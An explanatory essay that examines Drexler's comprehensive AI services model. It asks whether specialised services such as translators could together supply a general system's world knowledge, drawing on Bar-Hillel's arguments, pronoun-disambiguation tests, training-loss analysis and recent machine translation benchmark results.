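# Whether specialised AI services could together provide the deep, broad knowledge of a general system

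## What the question asks

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a large and growing set of systems is generally intelligent as a whole, though each system does a bounded job and none needs to be general. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Writers on the subject had usually pictured a very capable AI as something like a single mind that learns, plans and acts in every field. Drexler started from the services developers were already supplying, such as translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. He asked what would happen if the range of services kept growing and some of them were tools for building others.

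His motive was safety, but the proposal also contains a view about knowledge and capability that one can judge separately. The question is whether a set of specialised services could match the knowledge and abilities of a general system, meaning a single AI system that can itself perform, or learn to perform, tasks across most fields. The answer depends largely on what "together" means and on where in the set one looks for the knowledge.

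### What a service is

Drexler uses "services" for tasks performed on behalf of a client, who may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a tighter definition in his summary of Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*: an AI system is a service if it performs a task with bounded results, resources and time. A program that returns one chess move within a minute qualifies, but an open-ended money-maximiser with unrestricted internet access does not. Drexler (2018) raised the nature of that second system as a worry in a talk with the same title as the report. The definition doesn't limit how hard the task is or how well the system does it. It also allows systems that plan and act, since Drexler counts self-driving cars among the services people want.

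The word "service" refers to a function, however it is implemented. One neural network might provide a service, or fifty networks might provide it together, with a fifty-first coordinating them. A complex service can also use simpler ones. The number of services can therefore differ from the number of systems.

Drexler's standard example is translation. Each job ends when the translator returns the text in another language, and the next request starts afresh. He writes the translator's type as string → string, meaning a function that takes any sequence of characters and returns another. Neither chemistry nor history appears in that description, but Drexler would like the translator to know history, human motivation and, for a chemistry book, chemistry, because a translator that understands the subject translates better.

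### Knowing and doing

The example works only if we distinguish what a system knows from what it does. World knowledge here means information a system can use about how things are and behave, as distinct from knowledge of grammar or a file format. Its depth is how far the system can explain, infer and predict within a field, and its breadth is how many fields the system knows. Task scope is the range of tasks the system can and will perform. Either world knowledge or task scope can be broad while the other is narrow.

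| | Narrow or slight world knowledge | Broad world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task scope | A program that only plays Go | The ideal translator |
| Wide task scope | A dispatcher that passes requests to other services | A general assistant |

The Go program may beat every living player, but its deep knowledge is limited to Go. The general assistant, by contrast, can handle a range of tasks, such as answering questions about tin mining, drafting a letter to the mine and checking the calculations.

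The ideal translator might contain as much knowledge as the assistant. For example, it might use the melting point of tin to work out a smudged figure in a metallurgy textbook. But if a user asks it in English what the melting point of tin is, it returns the same question in French. Because its knowledge affects the translations but isn't available on request, a user who judged the translator by its range of tasks would badly underestimate how much it contains.

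The dispatcher is hard to classify by task scope. It accepts any request, identifies its type, and passes it to a service that can handle it. Its task scope is wide only if we count the work those services do, because the dispatcher itself just sorts requests. It still needs some knowledge of the subjects, since it has to distinguish a question about chemical solutions from one about crossword solutions. Drexler thinks that managing a complex operation takes rather different knowledge from doing the work. In his view, the manager of a chemical plant needs only a little of what the organic chemists and accountants know.

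A system's knowledge and task scope can diverge only so far. Drexler holds that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", such as driving skills in a translation system. That seems right for driving, which requires perception and control that a system may never learn from text. It is less obvious for question answering, because a translation system may already have most of what it needs to answer questions, and a modest amount of further training might be enough. A system with a narrow task scope may therefore lack an ability, or it may have the ability but have been given no way to use it.

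### Two claims, and the strain between them

The first of Drexler's two claims is that a narrow task can require deep and broad knowledge. His evidence is translation. He expects many other tasks to follow the same pattern but calls the range of such tasks "an open question". In some places he says broad knowledge would *improve* a translation, and in others that full human quality would *require* it. The weaker claim could be true even if most of that knowledge added only a small improvement.

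The second claim is that a set of services can be broader than any of its members. Drexler pictures tasks as spread across a space and each service as a tile covering one region, so many small tiles can together cover a large area.

Each claim is plausible alone, but together they are difficult to reconcile. If the ideal translator exists and knows every field that people write about, then one service in the set already has broad knowledge, and the breadth does not belong only to the set as a whole.

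The second claim could be about knowledge or about task scope. For each service *s*, let K(*s*) be the fields it knows to some fixed depth, and T(*s*) the tasks it can perform. The claim could mean that the union of all the K(*s*) is larger than any single K(*s*), or that the union of all the T(*s*) is larger than any single T(*s*). An ideal translator makes the first reading false, because its K is already the whole union. The second reading can still be true, because the translator's T contains only translation.

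The simplest way to reconcile the two claims is to read "no one service" as a remark about task scope. Drexler's own framing supports this. He asks whether broad knowledge and deep models of the world imply broad capabilities, and he answers no, with translation as the counterexample. This reading leaves both claims intact but makes the second very easy to satisfy, since any two services with different tasks have a wider scope together than either has alone. Whether the combined scope can grow to cover nearly everything remains uncertain. A critic could add that a set containing an all-knowing translator still includes a general system, at least as far as knowledge goes, and uses it for a single task.

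The other repair is to weaken the first claim by giving up depth. A translator of a chemistry textbook has to recognise which compound a sentence is about and notice when a translation would make the procedure absurd, but it may not have to plan a new synthesis. On this view, the translator knows something about every field but less about each than the specialist service does. If K counts only what a specialist would call knowledge, no single service comes close to the union.

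The knowledge that translation requires could also sit outside the translator. Drexler argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will, under the right pressures, not develop the same capability internally. A translator that could consult a chemistry service would then have little need to learn chemistry itself. Drexler also imagines the translator itself as a collection of modules, some trained on chemistry, some on history and some on mathematics, with soft boundaries, so that translating a book on the history of chemistry could draw on several. Since "service" names a function, this collection can fairly be called one service with broad knowledge or several with narrower knowledge. The second claim is true or false depending on whether one counts the whole translator or each module as a service.

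Drexler's remarks on translation and specialisation seem to conflict. He writes that translation calls for integrated knowledge of indefinite scope, but also that many blocks of specialised knowledge have little to do with one another, and that it is hard to imagine what a single system's generalisation across all human knowledge would even mean. This may be partly because he wrote the work as a series of separate documents between 2016 and 2018 and made, he says, only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology. The remarks also conflict less than they appear to, because those on specialisation concern everyday work, which rarely combines organic chemistry with customer relations. Translating a novel about a chemical company could require knowledge of both.

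### Three senses of "together provide"

Even if the specialised services all exist and each does its own job well, one could mean three things by saying that together they provide what a general system would.

The least demanding reading of the question is *coverage*, which means that for every task in some range, at least one service in the set can do it without help from the others. Coverage is relative to the range, so a set can cover everything a travel agency does and nothing a hospital does.

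*Pooling*, a stronger requirement, means reaching conclusions that follow from the combined knowledge of several services but that no single service holds. For example, a family might date a dress to 1840. A chemical-analysis service identifies the dye as mauveine, a history-of-science service reports that William Perkin first made mauveine in 1856, and an archive service has the family's letter with the 1840 date. Each service answers its own question correctly, but unless something combines the answers, nobody finds out that either the date is wrong or someone dyed the dress later.

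Dating dresses is itself a task, so full coverage would include a service for it, but the number of possible combinations of fields grows quickly. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Building a separate service for every combination that might someday matter is a poor plan, and it would be unnecessary if the services could pool their knowledge. A general system has to cover the same combinations, with the advantage that it holds the knowledge in one place, though it may still fail to combine it.

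The last sense is *learning new tasks*. Drexler takes general intelligence to require an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he includes that ability in the set as a service that develops other services. Shah explains that this service makes the set "comprehensive". When no existing service can perform a task, the service-developing service trains a new system for it or assembles one from existing parts. In his talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

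The question depends on a distinction Drexler draws between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. Drexler imagines an expert who can still solve hard problems after a drug has left them unable to form new long-term memories. The two abilities usually occur together in people, but software developers routinely separate them, since each released version of a system can stay fixed while the learning happens elsewhere. A set of services could then gain a new ability by adding a service, without changing any existing one. The first user of the new service would have to wait for the data and computation needed to build it.

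Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A set of fixed services might cover every task on a long list but fail on one that nobody foresaw. Another set might be very good at building new services and still leave the dress wrongly dated to 1840.

### Training, embeddings and foundation models

The evidence on these questions comes mostly from neural networks, and three ideas recur in it.

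A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, developers give it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. They don't write facts into the network. If a translation network ends up with knowledge of chemistry, it is because weights that carried this knowledge reduced its errors, and developers have to run experiments to find out whether that happened.

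The network represents a word, a sentence or an image as an embedding, a vector of tens to thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In a good embedding, similar things lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is the inner product of vectors *u* and *v* after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. For two randomly chosen directions in a space of many dimensions, it is almost always near 0, so a value well above 0 suggests that two things are related.

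A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples) or by giving it instructions. Drexler's report barely anticipates this approach. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, says the report left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. The essay excuses the omission because fine-tuning of language models had become popular only months before Drexler published.

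Drexler made much the same concession in his own review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology was providing translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He did not think this refuted the model. He argued that "generality facilitates specialization", since developers still adapt these systems to particular roles, and the adapted versions can be cheaper and more reliable.

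Whether the services share a model changes what the second claim can mean. If a translation service, a coding service and a medical service all run on one foundation model with different instructions, each draws on nearly the same broad knowledge, and they differ mainly in task scope. If developers trained the three separately on separate data, the knowledge may be divided among them, and pooling it then becomes a problem. A customer who sees only the three services may be unable to tell which arrangement is behind them.

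## Why translation needs knowledge of the world

The idea that a translator needs to know about the world as well as two languages is much older than Drexler's report. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, recalled in his 1960 survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of at least 200 full-time workers, many of them aiming for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel thought this goal unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether", even though by high quality he meant only what an average qualified translator produces.

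### The box in the pen

His argument, in the appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen."

The word "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. French and German use different words for the two, so someone translating a story in which a toy box is "in the pen" has to choose. Grammar allows both readings. The story doesn't mention any sizes, but readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big these objects are, and that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

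Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested settling a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, for whom authors write. A computer that lacks their background knowledge gains little from seeing more of the text. Associations between words have limits too. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the French *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would also wrongly choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen".

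When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called chimerical. People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows, without memorising it, that the room holds more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. In 1960 Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

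Bar-Hillel argued that translation at human quality takes knowledge of the world and that machines can't have that knowledge, so he concluded that they would never translate well. His claim about machines was a judgement about programs whose dictionaries and rules people wrote by hand, and it has not held up now that networks learn from enormous amounts of text. Drexler rejects that claim but accepts that translation takes knowledge of the world, which is a separate point. He therefore expects good translation systems to know a great deal.

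### Choices the source text leaves open

Bar-Hillel's example uses an ambiguous noun, but a pronoun can cause the same trouble. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, discusses pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. One sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the other ends with "small" instead. A system translating both into French, where a trophy (*le trophée*) is masculine and a suitcase (*la valise*) is feminine, has to choose between *il* and *elle* for "it".

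One can work out the right pronoun in three steps. The first is to find the nouns that "it" could grammatically refer to, which are the trophy and the suitcase. The second is to decide which of them could be causing the problem. An object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too large or the container is too small, so "it" refers to the trophy if the sentence says "too large" and to the suitcase if it says "too small". The third is to look up the gender of the French noun, which gives *il est trop grand* for the trophy and *elle est trop petite* for the suitcase. Only the second step requires knowledge of the world. Davis points out that word associations don't help with that step, because trophies and suitcases both come in large and small sizes. A network needn't follow these steps, but it has to produce the same pronouns.

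How much a translator must know depends on the target language. In Spanish the system could drop the pronoun and write *es demasiado grande* for "it's too large", since *grande* is the same in both genders. For "too small" it would still have to choose between *pequeño* and *pequeña*. Davis's general method for constructing such cases is to find a distinction that the target language requires and the source language leaves out, then write a sentence in which only background knowledge supplies it. The method also works for translation into English. In German, *ihre Mutter* can mean "her mother" or "their mother". If Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar, *ihre Mutter* refers to the kittens' mother if the text says she had died, and to Marie's mother if it says she was displeased.

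A wrong pronoun in a translation does not always mean that the system lacks knowledge of the world, because some pronouns can be translated using only the previous sentence as context. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one sentence says that the Church is merciful and the next says that "it" always welcomes the misguided lamb. The German word for church, *Kirche*, is feminine, so "it" has to become *sie*. A system that can see the first sentence needs to know the gender of *Kirche* but nothing about religion.

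The missing knowledge can also be technical. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) gives the example "slow neutrons and protons", in which the protons may or may not be slow too. A translator working into French has to decide where to put the adjective, and *neutrons lents et protons* makes only the neutrons slow. That would be the right choice in a passage about particles entering a heavy nucleus. Slow neutrons can get in, but slow protons hardly ever do, because protons and the nucleus are both positively charged and repel each other.

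An invented sentence from engineering combines this problem with that of the pronoun: "If you bolt an aluminium plate to an iron frame in seawater, it corrodes faster." In French, the plate (*la plaque*) is feminine and the frame (*le cadre*) is masculine. Two metals in contact in seawater behave like a battery. The metal that gives up electrons more readily corrodes faster than it would alone and protects the other. Aluminium gives them up more readily than iron, so the plate corrodes faster and the pronoun is *elle*. If the plate is copper, the iron frame corrodes faster instead, and the pronoun is *il*. Many people who speak both languages perfectly would have to look up which metal corrodes faster.

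### Drexler's version

Drexler extends the argument to every subject people write about, from geophysics and philosophy to sports. Translation needs knowledge of indefinite scope because nobody can predict the subject of the next text. That knowledge has to be integrated because one sentence can draw on several fields, as in a court judgment about a corroded bridge.

Drexler also predicts that as machine translation improves, there will be strong incentives to add broader and deeper knowledge. This seems plausible, because once a system handles grammar and common vocabulary well, more knowledge would prevent a larger share of its remaining mistakes. He saw the beginnings of this in Google's neural translation system of 2016, which its developers trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs in experiments. He thought systems of this kind gained, in effect, "knowledge of limited kinds yet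 indefinite scope" from large general collections of text, without anyone having to decide which subjects they should learn about.

One complication in Drexler's own account is that he imagines developers optimising a translation system for efficiency as well as quality. Knowledge takes up room in a network, so a fact has to improve the translations enough to justify the room it uses. A company may also have an incentive to please a customer who translates engineering manuals, but the training procedure only reduces a numerical measure of error, which rare facts may hardly affect.

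### How much training rewards rare knowledge

Developers train a translation network to predict the target sentence given the source sentence. They give it a source sentence *x* with a human translation *y*, and the network assigns a probability to each word of *y*, given *x* and the earlier words of *y*. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole translation:

q(*y* | *x*) = q(*y*₁ | *x*) × q(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × q(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

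The loss for the sentence is −log₂ q(*y* | *x*) bits, and training lowers the average loss over all the sentence pairs. A word adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, one bit if the probability was ½, and two bits if it was ¼.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because most sentences have several good translations and no system can know which one the human translator wrote. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, distinguish this part, the entropy, from the excess entropy that a better model could remove. They write about language models, but the distinction also applies to translation. A model that gives equal probability to two possible referents of a pronoun has a loss of one bit. If a human reader would have been certain of the referent, the whole bit is excess entropy.

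Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one sentence in fifty turns on a two-way choice that only world knowledge can settle, and that the two answers are equally common. A system without the knowledge can only guess, and it gets half of these sentences wrong:

error rate = 1/50 × 1/2 = 1% of sentences

extra loss = 1/50 × 1 bit = 0.02 bits per sentence

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) estimates that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55 bits of information, which is roughly how much the source sentence helps in predicting the translation. The missing knowledge would add another 0.02 bits, or about one part in 2,700.

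If one answer is much more common than the other, the knowledge helps even less. Suppose "it" refers to the first noun in nine of these cases out of ten. A system that has learned only this ratio loses 0.47 bits on each such sentence, or 0.009 bits averaged over all sentences. If it always chooses the first noun, it gets 0.2% of all sentences wrong. Bar-Hillel described a similar case, in which a Russian word almost always has the same English rendering in chemistry papers. A chemistry glossary will nearly always give the right translation, and in the exceptional case the result will be a sentence that makes sense but is wrong.

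The figure of one in fifty is made up, and the true one is hard to guess. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole article might contain none. The 0.02 bits are also the combined contribution of many facts. Relative sizes help to settle the meaning of sentences about furniture, luggage and parking, but the behaviour of aluminium next to iron will help with very few sentences. If 10,000 equally useful facts made up the 0.02 bits, each would contribute two millionths of a bit per sentence.

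Whether a network learns facts of so little value depends partly on its size. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. In one experiment, biographies of 320,000 people made up a fifth of the text. A model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb only when the researchers raised the share of biographies above 30%. The threshold was lower for larger models. The researchers compare the model to a solver of the knapsack problem, which packs the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. A network with limited capacity reaches the lowest average loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity, so it leaves out facts that come up too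 rarely. These were not translation systems, but training a translator on average loss creates the same trade-off.

Arora and Goyal give a reason to think that larger systems will learn this knowledge anyway. Most of a language model's loss is unavoidable entropy, so an improvement that is tiny relative to the total may remove a large part of the excess above that entropy. On the scaling law they use, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cut the excess roughly in half. Comparing 0.02 bits with 55 therefore understates the reward late in training, when the network has already learned grammar and common vocabulary and has little else left to gain. But the halving applies to the excess as a whole, so it doesn't show that errors about rare facts disappear as fast as errors about common ones. The results of Gu and colleagues suggest that errors about rare facts disappear late.

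Perfect translation may need deep knowledge of nearly everything, but translation that is good on average needs fairly little. A high average translation score is therefore weak evidence that a system has knowledge of a particular subject, such as chemistry.

Errors may matter more to users than the average loss suggests. An error rate of 1% means 50 mistakes in a book of 5,000 sentences, and a choice between two equally likely options adds one bit to the loss whether it concerns a suitcase or the dose of a drug. Bar-Hillel was particularly worried about smooth output that is right about 95% of the time, because readers would have few cues that something was wrong and might act on it. Developers who want to prevent such errors can change what the training rewards. Gu and colleagues got models to memorise many more biographies by including fewer people in the training data, so that each came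 up more often, and separately by adding shorter statements of the facts. Commercial pressure of the kind Drexler expects could lead developers to do something similar with chemistry or law, even if learning these subjects does little to reduce the loss on ordinary text.

### Translating a subject and knowing it

A system that translated chemistry papers as well as the best human translators would not obviously know chemistry. Human translators are the natural comparison. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Bar-Hillel wrote that a good translator of a novel needs some knowledge of the author's life and cultural background and of the society in which the novel is set. A historian of the period would recognise this as real knowledge. But a person can translate surgical textbooks well for twenty years without being able to perform surgery.

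Translating a technical text is easier than practising in its field, and takes shallower knowledge, because the author has already done the technical work. The translator of the sentence about the aluminium plate has to choose between two readings, and a ranking of metals by how readily they corrode is enough for that. An engineer choosing metals for a ship has to predict how fast the plate will corrode and decide whether paint or a block of zinc would prevent it.

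A translator who knows the ranking can choose the right pronoun for zinc bolted to copper without ever having read about that pair. Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs applies here, since texts vary without limit and no translator can store an answer for each one. How much a translator has to infer depends on how much the author leaves out. A beginner's manual will probably state which metal corrodes, but a paper for specialists may not, so its translator needs more of what the specialists know.

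Translators also have to follow authors who are mistaken. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. A translator of one of their treatises has to know what phlogiston was supposed to do, and would translate badly if she corrected the chemistry. Training on human translations similarly rewards a system for working out what the author meant. When the author is a competent modern chemist, the system usually needs to know some true chemistry to do this, but training doesn't further reward it for knowing where the author went wrong.

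## What translation systems have been found to know

Experiments can measure how much of this knowledge translation systems have, and the results have changed with the way developers build them. Until about 2020, most systems learned to translate almost entirely from sentences paired with human translations. Nearly all the leading ones now begin as general language models, which learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. The older systems are a cleaner test of Drexler's first claim, because whatever they knew about the world must have come from learning to translate.

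### History: learning from sentence pairs alone

The older design has an encoder and a decoder, which developers train together. The encoder computes a vector for each word in the source sentence. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "pen" gets a different vector in a sentence about ink than in one about toddlers. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it weights the encoder's vectors by how much they matter for the next word, combines them with what it has already written, and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

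Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, used a single encoder and decoder for many languages, with a marker on each source sentence to indicate the target language. In their largest experiment, they merged 12 language pairs into one network. It translated only slightly worse than a separate network for each pair, although it had far less capacity per language. Such a network could also translate between two languages that were not paired in its training data. For example, a network trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish could translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish.

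The researchers plotted the network's internal vectors and found that sentences with the same meaning lay close together, even when in different languages. They described this as "a form of interlingua representation". An interlingua is an intermediate code for meaning that all the languages share. Drexler cites the finding in his report.

The clusters are good evidence that the network represented meaning largely independently of language, but poor evidence that it knew much about the world. The English sentence "Iron protects aluminium in seawater" should lie close to its Japanese translation, and "Aluminium protects iron in seawater" should lie close to its own. A network can match both pairs correctly without any information about which metal corrodes.

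One way to find out what else the vectors contain is to reuse them for other tasks, as Bryan McCann and colleagues did in *Learned in Translation* (2017). They fed vectors from the encoder of an English-to-German translator to systems that judged the sentiment of reviews, classified questions or answered them. These systems did better than they had with ordinary word vectors alone, so what the encoder learned from translation was also useful for other tasks.

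McCann's result leaves open whether the useful part was grammar, word meaning or knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to separate these. They trained a classifier to use a translation system's encoder vectors to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with a separate set of sentences for each kind of inference. The vectors were most useful for inferences close to grammar, such as what part someone plays in an event, and less useful for working out what a pronoun refers to when that requires knowledge of the world.

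### Commonsense tests

Two later tests looked for this knowledge in the translations themselves. For *The Box is in the Pen*, whose title comes from Bar-Hillel's sentence, He and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,200 test items. Each has a Chinese sentence and two English translations, only one of which makes sense. Some items are difficult because a word has several meanings. Others have a sentence structure with two readings, and a reader can choose between them using common knowledge, sometimes with help from the context.

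The Chinese verb 背 can mean to carry on one's back or to recite from memory. One network trained only on sentence pairs translated a sentence containing it as "Schools require students to recite school bags."

A system taking the test doesn't have to write anything. It computes the probability of both translations and passes the item if q(right | *x*) is greater than q(wrong | *x*), so guessing gives 50%. The translation systems He and colleagues tested reached at most 60.1%. If a system knew the answer to a fraction *k* of the items and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

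*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

which equals 60.1% when *k* is about 0.20. The best result was therefore what one would expect from a system that could settle one item in five and tossed a coin for the others.

A second measure, consistency, compares paired items in which the same ambiguity needs opposite readings. A system that always translated 背 as "recite" would get one item of each pair right and the other wrong, so its accuracy would be 50% but its consistency would be zero. The highest consistency in the experiments was 31%, which suggests that the systems often chose the same reading regardless of context.

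*Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) did the same for pronouns, with thousands of English sentences of the trophy-and-suitcase kind. A system has to choose between two German, French or Russian translations that differ in the pronoun for "it", so chance is again 50%. Annotators for *CRoW* (2023), a later benchmark that reuses these sentences, used only the English to write down the commonsense fact that identifies what "it" refers to. The missing knowledge is therefore needed to understand the English, and fluency in German doesn't provide it.

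The translation networks did badly on Wino-X. Emelin and Sennrich measured how often a network was right and whether it favoured referents of one grammatical gender or in one position in the sentence. They concluded that the networks were prone to biases and often failed to identify the words, such as "large" or "small", that determine which noun a pronoun refers to. One would expect this if training on average loss rewards learning the common default much more than learning the exceptions.

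Both tests consist of sentences chosen for their difficulty, and the same systems translated most ordinary text acceptably. The networks were also small by later standards. Still, the tests provide little evidence that learning to translate had by itself produced broad knowledge of the world, or even the everyday knowledge that five-year-olds have about boxes and bags.

### Turning a general model into a translator

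A general language model can usually translate without special training, because the text it learned from is in many languages and includes some translations. Developers can instruct it to translate or tune it for the task.

*Tower* (2024) adapted Llama 2, Meta's general model with openly available weights, to translation in two stages, a method that later projects extended. The first stage continued the model's pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, using ten languages and some translated pairs. The second fine-tuned it on instructions paired with good responses, including requests to translate a document or correct a draft translation. The models beat other open models at several translation tasks and were competitive with GPT-4.

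*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that models trained on translated pairs in the first step did better than models that continued training only on single-language text, particularly in translating out of English. A plausible explanation is that Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text, already understood the English sentences fairly well and mainly needed training in expressing them in Korean or Dutch.

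Tuning for translation can damage a model's other abilities. Each training step changes weights that the model also uses for conversation or arithmetic, and the translation loss doesn't rise when the model gets worse at arithmetic. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this trade-off. After continued pre-training and fine-tuning, they trained the model to prefer the better of two responses, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, for instance by checking that an output follows the requested format.

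"Tower+: Bridging Generality and Translation Specialization in Multilingual LLMs" reports that, in its own tests, its largest model was the best available translator for widely used languages and also got top results on a multilingual version of Arena Hard, a test of general requests. A model trained to specialise in translation therefore doesn't have to lose its general abilities. Whether it does depends on what else its developers train it to do and whether they care about keeping those abilities, which a company that sells only translations might not.

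Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, compared models tuned for translation with the general models they came from. They trained Gemma 3, Google's open general model, first on translations by people and by stronger models, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded translations that scored highly on automatic quality measures. The tuned models kept Gemma 3's ability to translate text in images.

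The comparison used MetricX, a network that predicts how many errors human judges would find, so lower scores are better. Tuning lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 1.63 to 1.19 for English to German, and from 6.40 to 4.61 for English to Estonian. The tuned 12-billion model also beat the untuned 27-billion one, scoring 1.36 in German and 6.15 in Estonian. Because the reinforcement learning rewarded a version of the same measure, these figures probably exaggerate the improvement readers would notice.

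Even so, the 12-billion-parameter model translates better than the larger one while probably having less knowledge of subjects such as history or chemistry. It has less than half the parameters, and it would be surprising if training on translations had given it better knowledge of those subjects. If so, average translation quality must depend heavily on skills other than subject knowledge, at least once a model has as much knowledge as Gemma 3.

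### Dedicated translators and general models compared

The best-known comparison takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the organisers added 24, mostly general language models given plain instructions to translate. The organisers chose source texts that were as recent as possible, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. For about half of the language pairs, people marked the errors in the translations, and for most of those pairs they also scored each passage from 0 to 100.

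The winner was a general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished ahead of other models in 14 language pairs. But some much smaller dedicated translators came close to the top, and in a few cases reached it. Algharb, which its developers tuned from a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, ranked first for translation from English into Chinese. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, which was not tuned for translation, ranked between sixth and eleventh in the same direction.

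Algharb and the larger Qwen model differed in more than tuning. Algharb produced several candidate translations and chose among them using automatic quality estimates, while the organisers gave the Qwen model a generic prompt and switched off its reasoning mode. The annotators for English to Chinese also agreed rather weakly, with a correlation of 0.23.

The older kind of translation system had nearly disappeared, and all but one of the outside submissions used a language model. The organisers included NLLB, an encoder-decoder system that Meta built to translate among 200 languages. It did best from English into Bhojpuri, where it placed between eighth and tenth.

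Human translators were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that people judged. In Icelandic, however, the human translation beat the best system by 20 points. Machine translation had met Bar-Hillel's standard, the average qualified translator, in many languages.

This is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem, because the organisers chose texts, such as news, stories and social media posts, that annotators could judge without expertise in the subject. A system could do very well on these and still misplace the adjective in a passage about slow neutrons and protons. In additional tests of particular difficulties, leading systems still had trouble with specialist terminology and, in some language pairs, with the choice of gender. Knowledge of a subject also does not help a system that does not know the language. From English into Maasai, no system averaged more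 than 11.5 points out of 100.

For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored above 90, but even the best system in each language often scored lower. Part of this gap is luck, because the highest of many imprecise scores is usually too high. The rest suggests that the systems together could do better than any one of them if something could pick the best translation each time. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the following year built on a similar idea. A language model is prompted to write a series of candidate translations, refining them as it goes. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and choose the one with the most wins.

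Both general models and dedicated translation models have improved since 2025. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team tested its own translators and several general models on 20 language pairs from the 2026 WMT test. Some of the general models answered directly, and others wrote out a chain of reasoning first. Two language models scored the translations from 0 to 100.

| System | Type | Score when answering directly | Score when reasoning first |
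|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Dedicated | 85.6 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | General | 85.9 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General | – | 89.5 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | General | – | 87.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Dedicated | 66.5 | – |

Tencent's model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any piece of text, yet it did about as well as far larger general models that answered directly. The general models did better than Tencent's when they reasoned first.

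There is some reason to doubt the exact figures, because the developers of one competitor ran the test and one of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also has the highest score. With a different judge, the gap between Hy-MT3 and DeepSeek's reasoning mode shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.4. Automatic judges have been badly wrong before. In the 2025 round, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that people rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

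DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.7 when translating directly and 92.6 with reasoning, but its weights are the same in both modes, so the improvement did not come from learning anything new. Reasoning may have let the model use knowledge that it fails to use in a direct answer, for example by working out which metal corrodes before choosing a pronoun. It may also have just given the model a chance to revise its wording. In either case, judging a model by its direct translations can underestimate what it knows.

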